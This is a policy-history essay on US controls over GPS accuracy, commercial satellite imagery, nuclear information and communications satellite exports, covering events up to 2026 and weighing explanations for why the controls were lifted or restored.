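Jamming the civilian signal was easy in principle, because GPS signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, but it was harder to do without harming American forces. The civilian and military codes shared a frequency, L1. The military also broadcast its code on a second frequency, L2, so troops could in theory jam L1 and navigate with L2. However, most military receivers first locked on to the civilian code to find their place in the much longer military code, so they might have trouble starting if American forces jammed the civilian one.

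The Council thought the technology for receivers without this weakness already existed, and that the military could train its forces in less than three years to operate amid jamming. On that estimate, a well-funded effort begun in 1995 could have finished by about 1998.

The Pentagon took somewhat longer. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, gave the dates in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000). In December 1998 he asked the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed forces, to plan for the end of Selective Availability. Its working groups, which included all four services and the intelligence agencies, took 14 months. Officials had been testing regional denial for several years, and the test that convinced them came just before the Joint Staff's report of 17 February 2000, which recommended setting the error to zero.

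Money said that the department had "demonstrated the capability to negate GPS signals in a threat area". He would not explain how it worked or how large an area it could cover, but he suggested that the United States could deny GPS in the Balkans without affecting anyone in Berlin or Athens. Selective Availability could not be limited to one region in this way because it degraded the signal worldwide.

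A new military signal, called M-code, was meant to be a more permanent solution. The civilian signal is strongest at the centre frequency, while M-code puts most of its power into two bands on either side, so a jammer can block the centre and leave M-code usable. In 2000, officials did not expect to launch the first modernized satellite until 2003, so M-code can't have been the working substitute that allowed release, though it may have reassured the Pentagon about the future. It has also been slow and expensive. A ground control system built to manage it cost $6.3 billion before the Space Force cancelled the programme in April 2026, according to Porteous and Kaplan.

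### Why did release take until 2000?

The government had a commercial reason to end the restriction but no obvious deadline. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, forecast that the GPS market would be worth $42 billion between 1994 and 2004 if the error remained, and $64 billion if it was removed. Porteous and Kaplan, who quote these figures, date the forecast to 1994, but the firm's report to the National Research Council is dated May 1995 and covers only North America, from 1994 to 2003 (Dyment, 1995, *Appendix E Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton*).

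An extra $22 billion was a strong argument, but the industry was growing quickly anyway. More than 4 million receivers were in use by 2000, and officials valued that year's market at $8 billion. Some companies made money by correcting the error. Dyment listed services that charged $50 to $150 a month for accuracy of about a metre, and expected the least accurate kind of differential service to lose business if the government turned the error off.

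Unlike the encryption rules, Selective Availability did not put American companies at a disadvantage, because it affected Japanese and American receivers equally. The only comparable foreign signal came from Russia's GLONASS, which had no deliberate error. GLONASS reached its full 24 satellites around the start of 1996, but Russia could not afford to replace them, and the system was in steep decline by 2000. If a foreign alternative had forced the decision, it would more likely have come in 1996.

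Differential correction doesn't explain the delay either. It had badly weakened Selective Availability by 1995, when the Council called for an immediate end to the restriction, yet the Pentagon kept the error for five more years. The technique does help explain why Clinton promised in 1996 to end the restriction, and why the military eventually decided it was giving up little.

Release waited for regional denial, the ability to deny GPS to an adversary in a particular area. The 1996 directive made release depend on military preparation. The final test took place in early 2000, and Clinton approved the change on 28 April, ten weeks after the Joint Staff's report. Arthur Money, a Defense Department official, said that regional denial was the only thing holding up the decision.

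Officials had a reason to say so in public, since it made them look careful. But classified memos, since released by the Clinton Library (2026), contain much the same account. On 26 April, staff at the National Security Council and the White House science office advised their superiors that the decision was "not risk-free", but that new ways of blocking GPS by region helped make the risk acceptable. Every agency involved agreed. The substitution explanation depends on this kind of evidence, which was missing in the encryption cases.

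The first of two complications in the same memos is that the threat had shrunk. Staff reported that enemy weapons using GPS "have not materialized as expected", and Defense Secretary William Cohen concluded that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility". If the restriction was nearly worthless, the Pentagon might have dropped it without a substitute. Cohen's reasoning would help here, but the government still withholds almost all of his memo. The Pentagon defended Selective Availability in 1995, when differential correction was already common, and recommended ending it after regional denial worked. By then its view of the threat had also changed, so nobody can completely separate the influence of the substitute from that of the reduced threat.

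The other complication is diplomatic, because Europe was deciding whether to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. National Security Adviser Samuel Berger and science adviser Neal Lane told Clinton that acting now might influence the Europeans, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Three days later a reporter asked whether rival systems had prompted the decision. James Baker, who ran the government's ocean and weather agency, replied that they were "not really a driver". His answer was misleading, even if Galileo was only a secondary reason.

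An international conference on radio frequencies, where the United States wanted approval for a new GPS signal, was also due to open on 8 May. Money denied that the conference had affected the timing, though he said the change would be welcome there. Part of the delay was due to the schedule, because the first annual review was not due until 2000. But the Pentagon asked for release in the spring, soon after the test succeeded, even though it did not have to report until October and the directive would have let it wait until 2006.

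The political contest explanation fits the earlier years better. Congress, the Transportation Department and industry pushed the Pentagon into promising an end to the restriction and working on an alternative. By 2000 the contest was over. When a reporter asked whether anyone at home or abroad opposed the change, Lane could not think of anybody.

### Was it the speed of innovation?

Porteous and Kaplan argue that "the speed of American innovation" lay behind the commercial, technical and political reasons for release. Companies built receivers faster than the military could buy them. Engineers found ways around the error, while the Pentagon developed jamming and a better signal. Porteous and Kaplan think innovation also shaped the politics, because the booming civilian market helped the Pentagon justify an expensive modernization programme when defence budgets were flat or falling.

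Their best evidence for the political part is a 1997 agreement between the Defense and Transportation departments. Transportation would fund a second civilian signal, and Defense would investigate "an enhanced, exclusive military capability". The existing civilian code would not appear on the second frequency until the new military capability was working. The agreement covered new signals and did not settle what would happen to Selective Availability, but it shows that the Pentagon insisted on the same order, with military protection before civilian improvement.

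This argument convincingly explains why Selective Availability could not last forever, but it is much less useful for explaining why the policy ended when it did. Civilian innovation was already fast in 1991 and faster in 1995. The innovation that arrived shortly before release was the military's own ability to deny GPS regionally. If that was the innovation that mattered, the argument becomes a version of the substitution explanation.

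The Air Force probably had jammers early but needed years to show that it could use them without disabling its own forces. Porteous and Kaplan write that it had developed regional jamming systems by the early 1990s, but the Council found the available countermeasures inadequate in 1995, and Money dated the decisive test to 2000. If the early systems had been good enough, the substitution explanation would not easily account for the long delay.

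Porteous and Kaplan come close to the substitution explanation when they write that the restriction stayed in place for the years it took to create other protections. Their broader claim is also hard to test, because nearly any new receiver, workaround or weapon counts as innovation, so almost any release date would fit. The substitution explanation is easier to test, because ending Selective Availability in 1996 without a working alternative would have counted against it.

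### Galileo, BeiDou and the power to deny

The Clinton administration told the public that it did not intend to use Selective Availability again, but privately it kept the option. Clinton's order to Cohen forbade any action that would prevent the military from reactivating the error, and Berger and Lane explained that it might be useful against an unexpected threat. The military code also stayed encrypted. The substitution explanation would predict this from agencies that trusted their new tool but had never used it in a major war.

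The government did not need to degrade the civilian signal again. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it announced that its policy had not changed, and in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, it repeated that it could deny GPS in a war zone without affecting civilians elsewhere (*Selective Availability*). In September 2007 President Bush accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to stop buying satellites that could degrade the signal. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) presented this decision as proof that users around the world could count on GPS.

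Foreign governments had long doubted the American commitment to GPS. In 1995 a report to Congress warned that Selective Availability "sustains foreign doubts" about that commitment, according to Lopez, and the National Research Council hoped that ending the policy might forestall rival systems. But China launched its first two BeiDou satellites in late 2000, European governments approved the development of Galileo in March 2002, and both systems now cover the world.

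China started BeiDou in 1994, so the project can't have been a reaction to the announcement of May 2000. An American promise about civilian accuracy probably wouldn't have stopped it either, because a military that might have to fight the United States has good reason not to depend on an American signal, even an undegraded one.

Europe is a better test, because its governments were allies and had not yet committed themselves to building Galileo. The end of Selective Availability removed one of their complaints, but Clinton had paired it with the ability to deny the signal regionally, so European governments would get a more accurate signal and still have no say over when Washington switched it off. Their decision to go ahead with Galileo suggests that dependence worried them more than accuracy did. The decision isn't proof, since they also wanted contracts for their aerospace companies, a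 share of a growing market and a backup if GPS failed.

Galileo and BeiDou complicated the American substitute, jamming, because an enemy whose receiver can use either system loses little if the United States jams only GPS. Washington saw this early and objected to a European plan to broadcast Galileo on the same part of the spectrum as the American military's M-code signal, since jamming Galileo would then have meant jamming its own forces' signal. In 2004 the two sides agreed on signals that avoided the conflict.

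Foreign satellite systems have also made the old restriction almost impossible to bring back. Most new phones can use several countries' satellites, so if the United States degraded GPS again, many users would get their position from the other systems. The spread of these systems had little effect on when the United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, but it now does more than any American promise to keep that signal accurate.

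## Satellite image resolution limits: what licensing and government purchase can do

The US government could degrade the civilian GPS signal itself because it owned the satellites. The American satellites that take detailed pictures of the Earth for sale belong to private companies, so the government has had to control them through licences, contracts and requests. For years it limited how sharp the pictures they sold could be. It had lifted most of those limits by 2023, but in 2026 the two best-known American companies withheld or restricted recent pictures of much of the Middle East without a formal order to do so.

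### Ground sample distance

The usual measure of sharpness is ground sample distance, the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. People in the industry often call this "resolution". A smaller number means a sharper picture, and at 1 metre each pixel covers one square metre.

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres. Dividing that by the area of one pixel shows that the car fills about 8 pixels at a resolution of 1 metre, about 32 at 0.5 metres, and 90 at 0.3 metres. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels on the car, so a small change in a legal limit on resolution can greatly change how much detail an image shows.

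American analysts grade pictures by the tasks they can do with them, using the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale. Roughly, its civilian version gives:

| Ground sample distance | Pixels on the car | What an analyst can do with a good picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 | Find a tennis court |
| 1 m | 8 | Tell a flat railway wagon from a box wagon |
| 0.5 m | 32 | Tell a saloon car from an estate car |
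| 0.3 m | 90 | Make out single sleepers under a railway track |

An analyst studying military targets can tell from a 1-metre image whether a radar is on a trailer or a vehicle. At half a metre, the analyst can tell apart models of small helicopter. Haze, poor light or a slanting view can make either task impossible. Even at 0.25 metres, a standing person seen from above covers only two or three pixels, so nobody can recognise a face.

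### From the 1992 Act to quarter-metre pictures

France had sold images at 10-metre resolution since 1986, and in 1992 Russia began selling 2-metre images from its military satellites. That October Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which required private operators to get a licence from the Commerce Department and to run their satellites in a way that protected national security. The department assigned licensing to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Export controls on the satellites themselves were separate and stricter.

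In March 1994 President Clinton issued a directive on how to use this power. Officials would look favourably on a system if equivalent pictures were available abroad or soon would be. In exchange, operators had to let the government stop them from collecting or selling pictures in a crisis, which became known as shutter control. The Commerce Department soon licensed satellites with 1-metre resolution. The first to reach orbit, Ikonos, launched on 24 September 1999, when no foreign company was selling pictures that sharp.

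At the end of 2000 the US Commerce Department began licensing half-metre satellite images, and half a metre became the limit for ordinary customers. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, took pictures at 0.41 metres, but its owner had to coarsen them to 0.5 metres before selling them to anyone without special US approval. Civilians got a deliberately degraded product, as they had with GPS under Selective Availability.

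DigitalGlobe, by then the only large American seller of high-resolution pictures, asked the government to relax the limit. In April 2014 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said the intelligence agencies supported the request, and the Commerce Department approved it in June. The company could sell 0.4-metre pictures at once and 0.25-metre pictures six months after its next satellite, WorldView-3, began operating. Even WorldView-3, its best satellite, had a resolution of about 0.31 metres, slightly coarser than the new limit allowed.

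DigitalGlobe argued for relaxing the limit partly because of foreign competition. Its main European rival, Airbus, was selling half-metre images, so the old limit left the two companies level and relaxing it gave DigitalGlobe a lead. Gaining a lead is a commercial reason for release, but a different one from losing sales to a better foreign product.

### How the 2020 rule sorts satellites

The 2014 decision changed a number and left the system alone. Officials could still attach conditions to each licence case by case, and companies complained of long delays and unpredictable results. A first attempt at reform in 2019 would have sorted satellites by how much risk they posed. Companies objected, and the final version, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), asks what customers can already buy elsewhere. It works like this:

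1. **Compare.** Officials compare what the proposed satellite can collect with what is already on the market. They look at the basic data before any enhancement, and resolution is only one factor. How often the satellite can photograph a place also counts, for instance.
2. **Assign a tier.** As NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) defines it, a satellite goes in Tier 1 if suppliers without an American licence, such as foreign companies, already offer substantially the same data. It goes in Tier 2 if only other American licensees do. Tier 3 is for satellites whose data nobody else offers.
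3. **Attach conditions.** Tier 1 operators have only basic duties. Those in Tiers 2 and 3 must also obey "limited-operations directives", the new name for shutter control. Tier 3 operators can face extra temporary conditions as well, for at most three years.
4. **Move satellites down.** If foreign companies catch up, the secretary of commerce can reassign a satellite to a lower tier. From then on the operator has to meet only the conditions of the new tier, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*.

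Suppose an American company is the first to sell a new kind of satellite radar image. It starts in Tier 3, perhaps with a ban on selling the sharpest version. If a second American company matches it, both would move to Tier 2. Once a Finnish or Chinese company sells the same thing, both American companies belong in Tier 1 and, according to National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing* (2020), no longer have to obey orders to limit their operations.

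The reform also ended most operating restrictions, including limits on resolution, and stopped the government from adding conditions after it had issued a licence, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership in Commercial Satellite*. Foreign availability now determines which rules apply to satellites, whereas in 1996 Clinton removed Commerce's duty to consider foreign encryption products.

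### Foreign availability in law and in practice

On paper this is the diffusion explanation turned into a procedure. What officials did with it fits less neatly.

The first set of Tier 3 conditions expired on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them from companies' licences. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping them. The conditions varied by company and the government did not publish a full list, but its announcement described the satellites as the country's "most capable, unmatched" commercial systems. If they were unmatched, the government lifted the conditions before any foreign equivalent existed, which, like the 2014 decision, counts against the strict version of the diffusion explanation.

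In the 2020 rule, as quoted by SpaceRef, officials reasoned that indefinite restrictions would fail because new technology "in time, is likely to spread to foreign operators". This is sensible policy, but it doesn't explain why the government relaxed its restrictions when it did, since the same reasoning would apply at almost any time.

The same passage also contains a substitution argument, that the temporary conditions would give the government "time to adopt measures to mitigate the harm". Such measures might include camouflage, or moving equipment when no satellite is overhead. In April 2026 General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, said that planners were not in the habit of including an enemy's use of commercial pictures in their war games, according to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026). That suggests the armed forces had not fully adapted by the 2023 deadline.

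Pressure from industry probably explains the timing better than either. Companies defeated the 2019 draft and got a rule under which conditions lapse unless an agency can justify them. Under the old system, the Pentagon could have left a restriction in place by doing nothing.

### The limit on pictures of Israel

Congress had already applied a foreign-availability test to one country. The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, part of the 1996 defence authorization law, bars American companies from collecting or selling pictures of Israel that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources. NOAA interpreted this as a 2-metre limit and extended it to the Palestinian territories.

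At a resolution of 2 metres, a car covers two pixels and a small house perhaps thirty. Researchers who wanted to study demolished homes or damaged archaeological sites could see very little in American images. Most of the public had the same problem, because popular online maps relied on American companies.

The US limit on the resolution of satellite images of Israel was supposed to match what was already on the market. Airbus sold images of Israel at a resolution of around half a metre from about 2012, and archaeologists at Oxford pointed this out, but NOAA reviewed the limit in 2018 and kept it. The government did not change the limit from 2 metres to 0.4 until 2020, according to KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking website.

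The law made foreign availability the test, yet the restriction stayed in place for about eight years after foreign images became sharper than it allowed. Officials had to judge when those images were available enough, and they had diplomatic reasons to wait. No large American company had much to gain from fighting them, because Israel is a small market. The 2020 rule leaves the same kind of judgement to the secretary of commerce, so its tiers could also lag behind the market.

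### Shutter control and the Afghanistan purchase

The government has never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* investigation. Its best opportunity came in October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan and Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all the pictures Ikonos took of Afghanistan instead of asking Commerce for an order. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month and let the arrangement lapse after the second.

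A shutter control order would have been legally risky. News organizations had argued for years that shutter control was a prior restraint, a government ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow. According to CJR, the licensing law largely avoids this problem because an order goes to a satellite company and not to a newspaper. That may be right, but no court has ruled on it, and the government lost a similar argument over encryption source code in 1999. If the government had used shutter control in Afghanistan and lost in court, it might have lost the power altogether.

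Buying the pictures avoided that risk, since any customer may pay for exclusive rights. It was also simpler because a purchase needed only a contract, while an order required the secretary of commerce to consult other departments and justify the restriction. The company earned money instead of losing customers, so it had no reason to object. The military also got pictures it could use and, because they were unclassified, show to allies.

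The purchase worked because there was only one satellite to buy pictures from. Today, Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than two hundred satellites, which together photograph most of the world's land about once a day. Other American, European and Chinese companies sell pictures too. To buy all the pictures of a war zone, a government would need every company to cooperate, including those in countries that want it to lose.

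States still buy exclusive access for their own use. In 2026 Germany ordered dedicated satellite capacity for its civil authorities, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access to Dedicated Satellite* (2026). The contract guarantees Germany images but doesn't stop anyone else from buying them of the same places.

### Ukraine's access in March 2025

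In early March 2025, President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. The government also suspended Ukraine's accounts on an American platform that distributes unclassified commercial satellite images. Most of the images came from Maxar, which had absorbed DigitalGlobe and now sells images under the name Vantor. The government restored access within days, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

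The US government had bought the pictures along with the right to share them, and it stopped sharing them with Ukraine without using any licensing power. Ukraine could still buy pictures directly from companies, including American ones, so the effect was narrower than that of a licensing order. But Ukraine had planned around the free supply and lost it without notice in the middle of a war.

Other governments noticed. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from states that wanted satellites and data of their own.

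### The Middle East restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, killing about 175 people, most of them children. Journalists used satellite pictures and videos to show that an American Tomahawk was probably responsible, which President Trump denied. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists. Before the Pentagon had given details, CNN also published pictures of a base in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six Americans.

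On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to fourteen days and added Iran and allied bases. It called this an independent decision to keep Iran from using the pictures to find targets. Three people in the industry told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to restrict access.

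On 4 April Planet went much further and told customers that it would withhold pictures of the region indefinitely, going back to 9 March, because the government had asked all providers to do so (Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It would make exceptions case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Vantor said that the government had not contacted it and that it was following its own long-standing policy for conflicts, but that policy seems to have tightened. In March, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, the company said it would not delay pictures of the region for its free service to journalists, though it never shared pictures of American or allied forces. By early April, it was slowing distribution of pictures of the Persian Gulf.

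Restrictions loosened slowly after the summer began. In early July Planet restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), a Russian-language report from Israel. In October the American reseller Apollo Mapping wrote that the zones where it could not deliver high-resolution pictures had "shrunk significantly" (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). In late November Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes an opinion article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, described access to Planet's imagery as only partly restored. The restricted areas had included Gaza and southern Lebanon.

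It is unclear whether the restrictions protected American troops. Officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial pictures to choose targets, which is a legitimate reason for a delay, but CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from an American company. Iran had other sources, including a satellite that a Chinese company built and launched for it, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying it with pictures. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped covering.

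The indefinite hold is harder to justify than the delay. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem, since troops and mobile equipment have usually moved by then. He guessed that the hold lasted longer because of embarrassment about what the pictures had revealed. The Pentagon declined to explain, so this is unconfirmed. An indefinite hold might have helped to hide damage to fixed targets such as radars, making it harder for Iran to tell whether to strike them again.

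But Iran had its own pictures of that damage and published them. *The Washington Post* used 128 of them to document at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). Its reporters checked most of the Iranian pictures against much less sharp, freely available ones from a European satellite programme. The European pictures could confirm that something had changed at a site, but for detail the reporters relied on Iran's pictures and older ones from Planet. The restrictions therefore slowed journalists and aid organizations more than they limited what Iran could see.

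### Does the largest customer need formal limits?

The US government is the largest customer of these companies, and it increasingly buys from AI companies too. In 2001, 2025 and 2026 it got what it wanted without using its licensing power. Each method it might have used has a different built-in limit:

| Method | What it rests on | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutter-control order | The operator's licence, in Tiers 2 and 3 | It must cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, and a court could review it |
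| Exclusive purchase | A contract | The price, and the number of suppliers |
| Cutting off a user | The government's rights in pictures it has bought | The user can buy elsewhere |
| Request | The company's consent | The company can refuse |

Companies have good reason not to refuse. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, reportedly spends about $400 million a year on commercial pictures. Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025) reports that the White House cut this money and a House committee voted to restore it, which must have reminded companies how much they depend on officials' goodwill. Defence and intelligence work is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. In 2012 the government cut back a large contract with GeoEye, DigitalGlobe's only big American rival, and within months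 GeoEye had agreed to be taken over by DigitalGlobe.

Besides having money at stake, Planet and Vantor may not have wanted their pictures to help kill American soldiers, and Planet had already delayed pictures of Gaza in 2023. They also knew that a request might become an order. Because the companies had all of these reasons at once, their agreeing when asked doesn't show which one mattered most.

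Still, the request achieved something an order might not have. The 2020 rule would have required officials to keep an ordered restriction small and short, and they would have struggled to show that an indefinite hold on pictures of Gaza met that standard. Commerce could not have issued a limited-operations directive at all for any of the satellites that were in Tier 1. The reform had narrowed the government's formal power but not its influence as a customer, so the main effect of the legal limits in 2026 may have been to make asking more attractive than ordering.

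This fits the political contest explanation. The encryption companies, which had little government business to lose, fought for years, while the satellite companies gave way within weeks. The evidence only partly supports the substitution explanation. Officials knew from 2001 that they could make a purchase instead of issuing an order, well before they dropped most licence conditions, but there is no sign that this persuaded them to do so.

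As a customer, a government can influence only companies that want its business. Airbus kept supplying pictures of Iran to American news organizations, although it would not say whether it had delayed or degraded any. Washington had to use diplomacy with European governments, and by mid-July the European Union had delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, according to Kelevitch. Washington had no such influence over MizarVision, a Chinese company that published pictures of American forces before and during the war.

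Using this influence also gives customers a reason to leave. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which Washington cannot switch off. Kelevitch notes that this independence is incomplete, because a Finnish company helped build the satellites and Finland applies European export rules. The Emirates have at least changed whom they depend on. If other states do the same, American companies will lose sales, and a future American request will cover a smaller share of the market.

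Some members of Congress seem to think voluntary requests are not enough. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill with measures to stop satellite companies from sharing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" with the public, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. Militarnyi reports that the committee also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate the companies that work with the government. A written rule would treat every company alike, while requests may reach only some of them (Vantor said nobody had contacted it). A rule would also give journalists something to challenge in court, which voluntary requests have never done.

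## Technologies that stayed controlled or were controlled again

Controls on encryption exports, the civilian GPS signal and satellite images were all greatly loosened, although requests have since brought back some limits on images. In a study of only these cases, anything they share, such as unhappy companies or foreign competitors, will look like a cause of release, even though it might be just as common where governments kept control. Nuclear technology, communications satellites and secret patent applications provide a check, because in each case the US government kept control for decades or took it back.

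### Atomic energy: the Acts of 1946 and 1954

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In April 1940 American physicists agreed not to publish work that might help Germany. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed in 1942 that leading physicists no longer appeared in American and British journals. He concluded from this that the research had become secret and urged Stalin to start building a uranium bomb.

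After the war Congress had to decide how much secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, from December 1945, favoured free publication of basic science but gave the government a monopoly on owning fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and McMahon's committee became stricter about information too.

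The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. This is the origin of the "born classified" rule. The senators did not expect secrecy to work for long. In their report, they described the secrets as matters that "other nations can and will discover" and acknowledged that the protection was weakening every day.

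By 1953 companies wanted to build reactors. President Eisenhower told Congress that many of the restrictions were based on an American monopoly on atomic weapons that no longer existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and run reactors under licence, and see some Restricted Data if they followed the commission's security rules. The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, so the government kept control of weapons information. It also continued to own all fissile material until 1964, when Congress let companies own it under licence.

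### The commission avoids a test

The commission was much less confident about secrets that private companies produced for themselves. In 1960 several American firms wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that separates the uranium used in bombs. European companies had done much of the recent research, so refusing the American firms would have put them at a disadvantage. But centrifuges might make bomb material cheaper to produce, in small plants that were easy to hide. In 1961 the commission brought the technology under its permit system, even for companies that didn't want any of the commission's secrets.

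Its staff then spent five years working on a general rule for "Private Restricted Data", an effort that Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, described in a study for the House committee. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so plainly. The New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union thought the rule violated the First Amendment. In January 1969 the commissioners postponed the rule for more legal study, and they never issued it.

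Later that year a Michigan company, KMS Industries, consulted the commission about using lasers to set off tiny fusion reactions, work that might have helped someone design a hydrogen bomb. The commission claimed more power over private ideas than any other American agency, but it preferred to get a signed agreement. It went back to an older method, a contract that paid the company nothing but gave officials a legal basis for secrecy.

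### Why the *Progressive* case settled nothing

The test came anyway in 1979, after *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned the writer Howard Morland to investigate nuclear secrecy. On 27 February its managing editor sent Morland's draft to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its accuracy, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia article. The officials decided it contained Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He issued a preliminary injunction later that month.

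Morland said he had only put together public information. The government replied that most of the restricted material was not public in that form, and that nobody had published a correct description of the design. It also argued that data could be restricted even if Morland had worked it out himself. Warren thought he had to choose between "the right to continued life" and freedom of the press, and chose the first.

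To win the lawsuit, Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that Morland had correctly described the basic principles of a hydrogen bomb, even though the Energy Department's security rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm this kind of information.

No higher court ruled on the secrecy rule. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a private citizen interested in nuclear weapons wrote an 18-page letter arguing that officials had already let their own scientists publish the main ideas. A Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September 1979. The Justice Department dropped its case because the injunction no longer protected anything, and on 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal in a single word. The magazine ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

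A preliminary injunction lasts only until a trial, and this case never had one. In a settlement a year later, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the defendants paid their own legal costs of about $250,000. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record. The House committee judged the value of his decision as a precedent "unclear".

Diffie and Landau are too confident in their belief that the government gave up because it would almost certainly have lost on appeal. (Their paper also misdates the case to 1997 and calls the author Robert Morland.) The government had won the only ruling on the merits of the injunction, and it had an obvious reason to stop once the information was in a newspaper. Still, its own lawyers had doubted the rule since the 1960s, so they may have been glad to avoid an appeal.

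The Energy Department told Congress that the law had worked well. Representative Paul McCloskey, who disagreed, asked one of the department's lawyers whether the threat of using the law was a better weapon than the law itself. The lawyer answered that this "may very well be true". The threat was strongest against government scientists, who were easier to convict than journalists. The law left an obvious gap for private citizens, who could legally possess Restricted Data and did not have to submit manuscripts for review.

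### Did scarce material or secret knowledge make nuclear control last?

Nuclear weapons have stayed controlled mostly because fissile material is scarce, though the effect of scarcity is hard to separate from that of secrecy. The basic idea of the hydrogen bomb has been public since 1979, yet the number of nuclear powers has stayed small. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, publication should have made more difference. A country that wants to build a hydrogen bomb still needs fissile material and a working atomic bomb to set it off.

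But producing the material takes knowledge, which can also leak. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years of industrial work and special parts from abroad, which other governments could look for and sometimes block. Secrecy delayed countries that wanted the bomb, but controls on materials and equipment kept working after the secrets leaked.

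Physical controls don't fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built them chose not to because they had signed a treaty or relied on an ally's protection. Vermeer's dozens of capable countries include these, so we can't tell from the small number of nuclear-armed countries how well the controls would have worked if every capable country had tried.

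The information rule has lost most of its usefulness against outsiders. The House committee warned in 1980 that the Energy Department might be left with a "virtually unenforceable" law, but Congress kept the rule. The diffusion explanation correctly predicts the limits of government control in this case, but wrongly predicts that the rule would be repealed. Keeping the rule caused officials little trouble because they seldom used it against the public, and they could still threaten to use it.

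### Communications satellites, 1992 to 2014

Communications satellites are the clearest American example of a technology that was controlled again. The government moved commercial ones from the munitions list to the dual-use list in two stages, in 1992 and 1996. By October 1996 the Commerce Department was responsible for all of them, according to The Space Review, an online magazine.

A Long March rocket had already failed in China in January 1995 while carrying Apstar 2, a satellite built by the American company Hughes. Another failed there in February 1996 with Intelsat 708, built by Space Systems/Loral. The insurers required an analysis of the failures, and the manufacturers worked on it with the Chinese. According to The Space Review, the Commerce Department reviewed the analysis, decided that a 1994 licence covered it, and allowed it to be sent to China.

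A rocket that launches satellites has a lot in common with a long-range missile, so advice about one may improve the other. The companies that gave such advice eventually faced millions of dollars in penalties. Learn Export Compliance's *Satellites and Spacecraft Shift from USML to CCL* points out that the main violations concerned rocket technology, not satellite technology.

Congress nevertheless returned all satellites and their parts to the munitions list from 15 March 1999, through a defence law enacted on 17 October 1998. The law also took away the president's power to remove them from the list again. It covered sales to allies as well as to China, which was a very broad response to two incidents. But the change made political sense, because Commerce had approved the analysis and would no longer control satellite exports.

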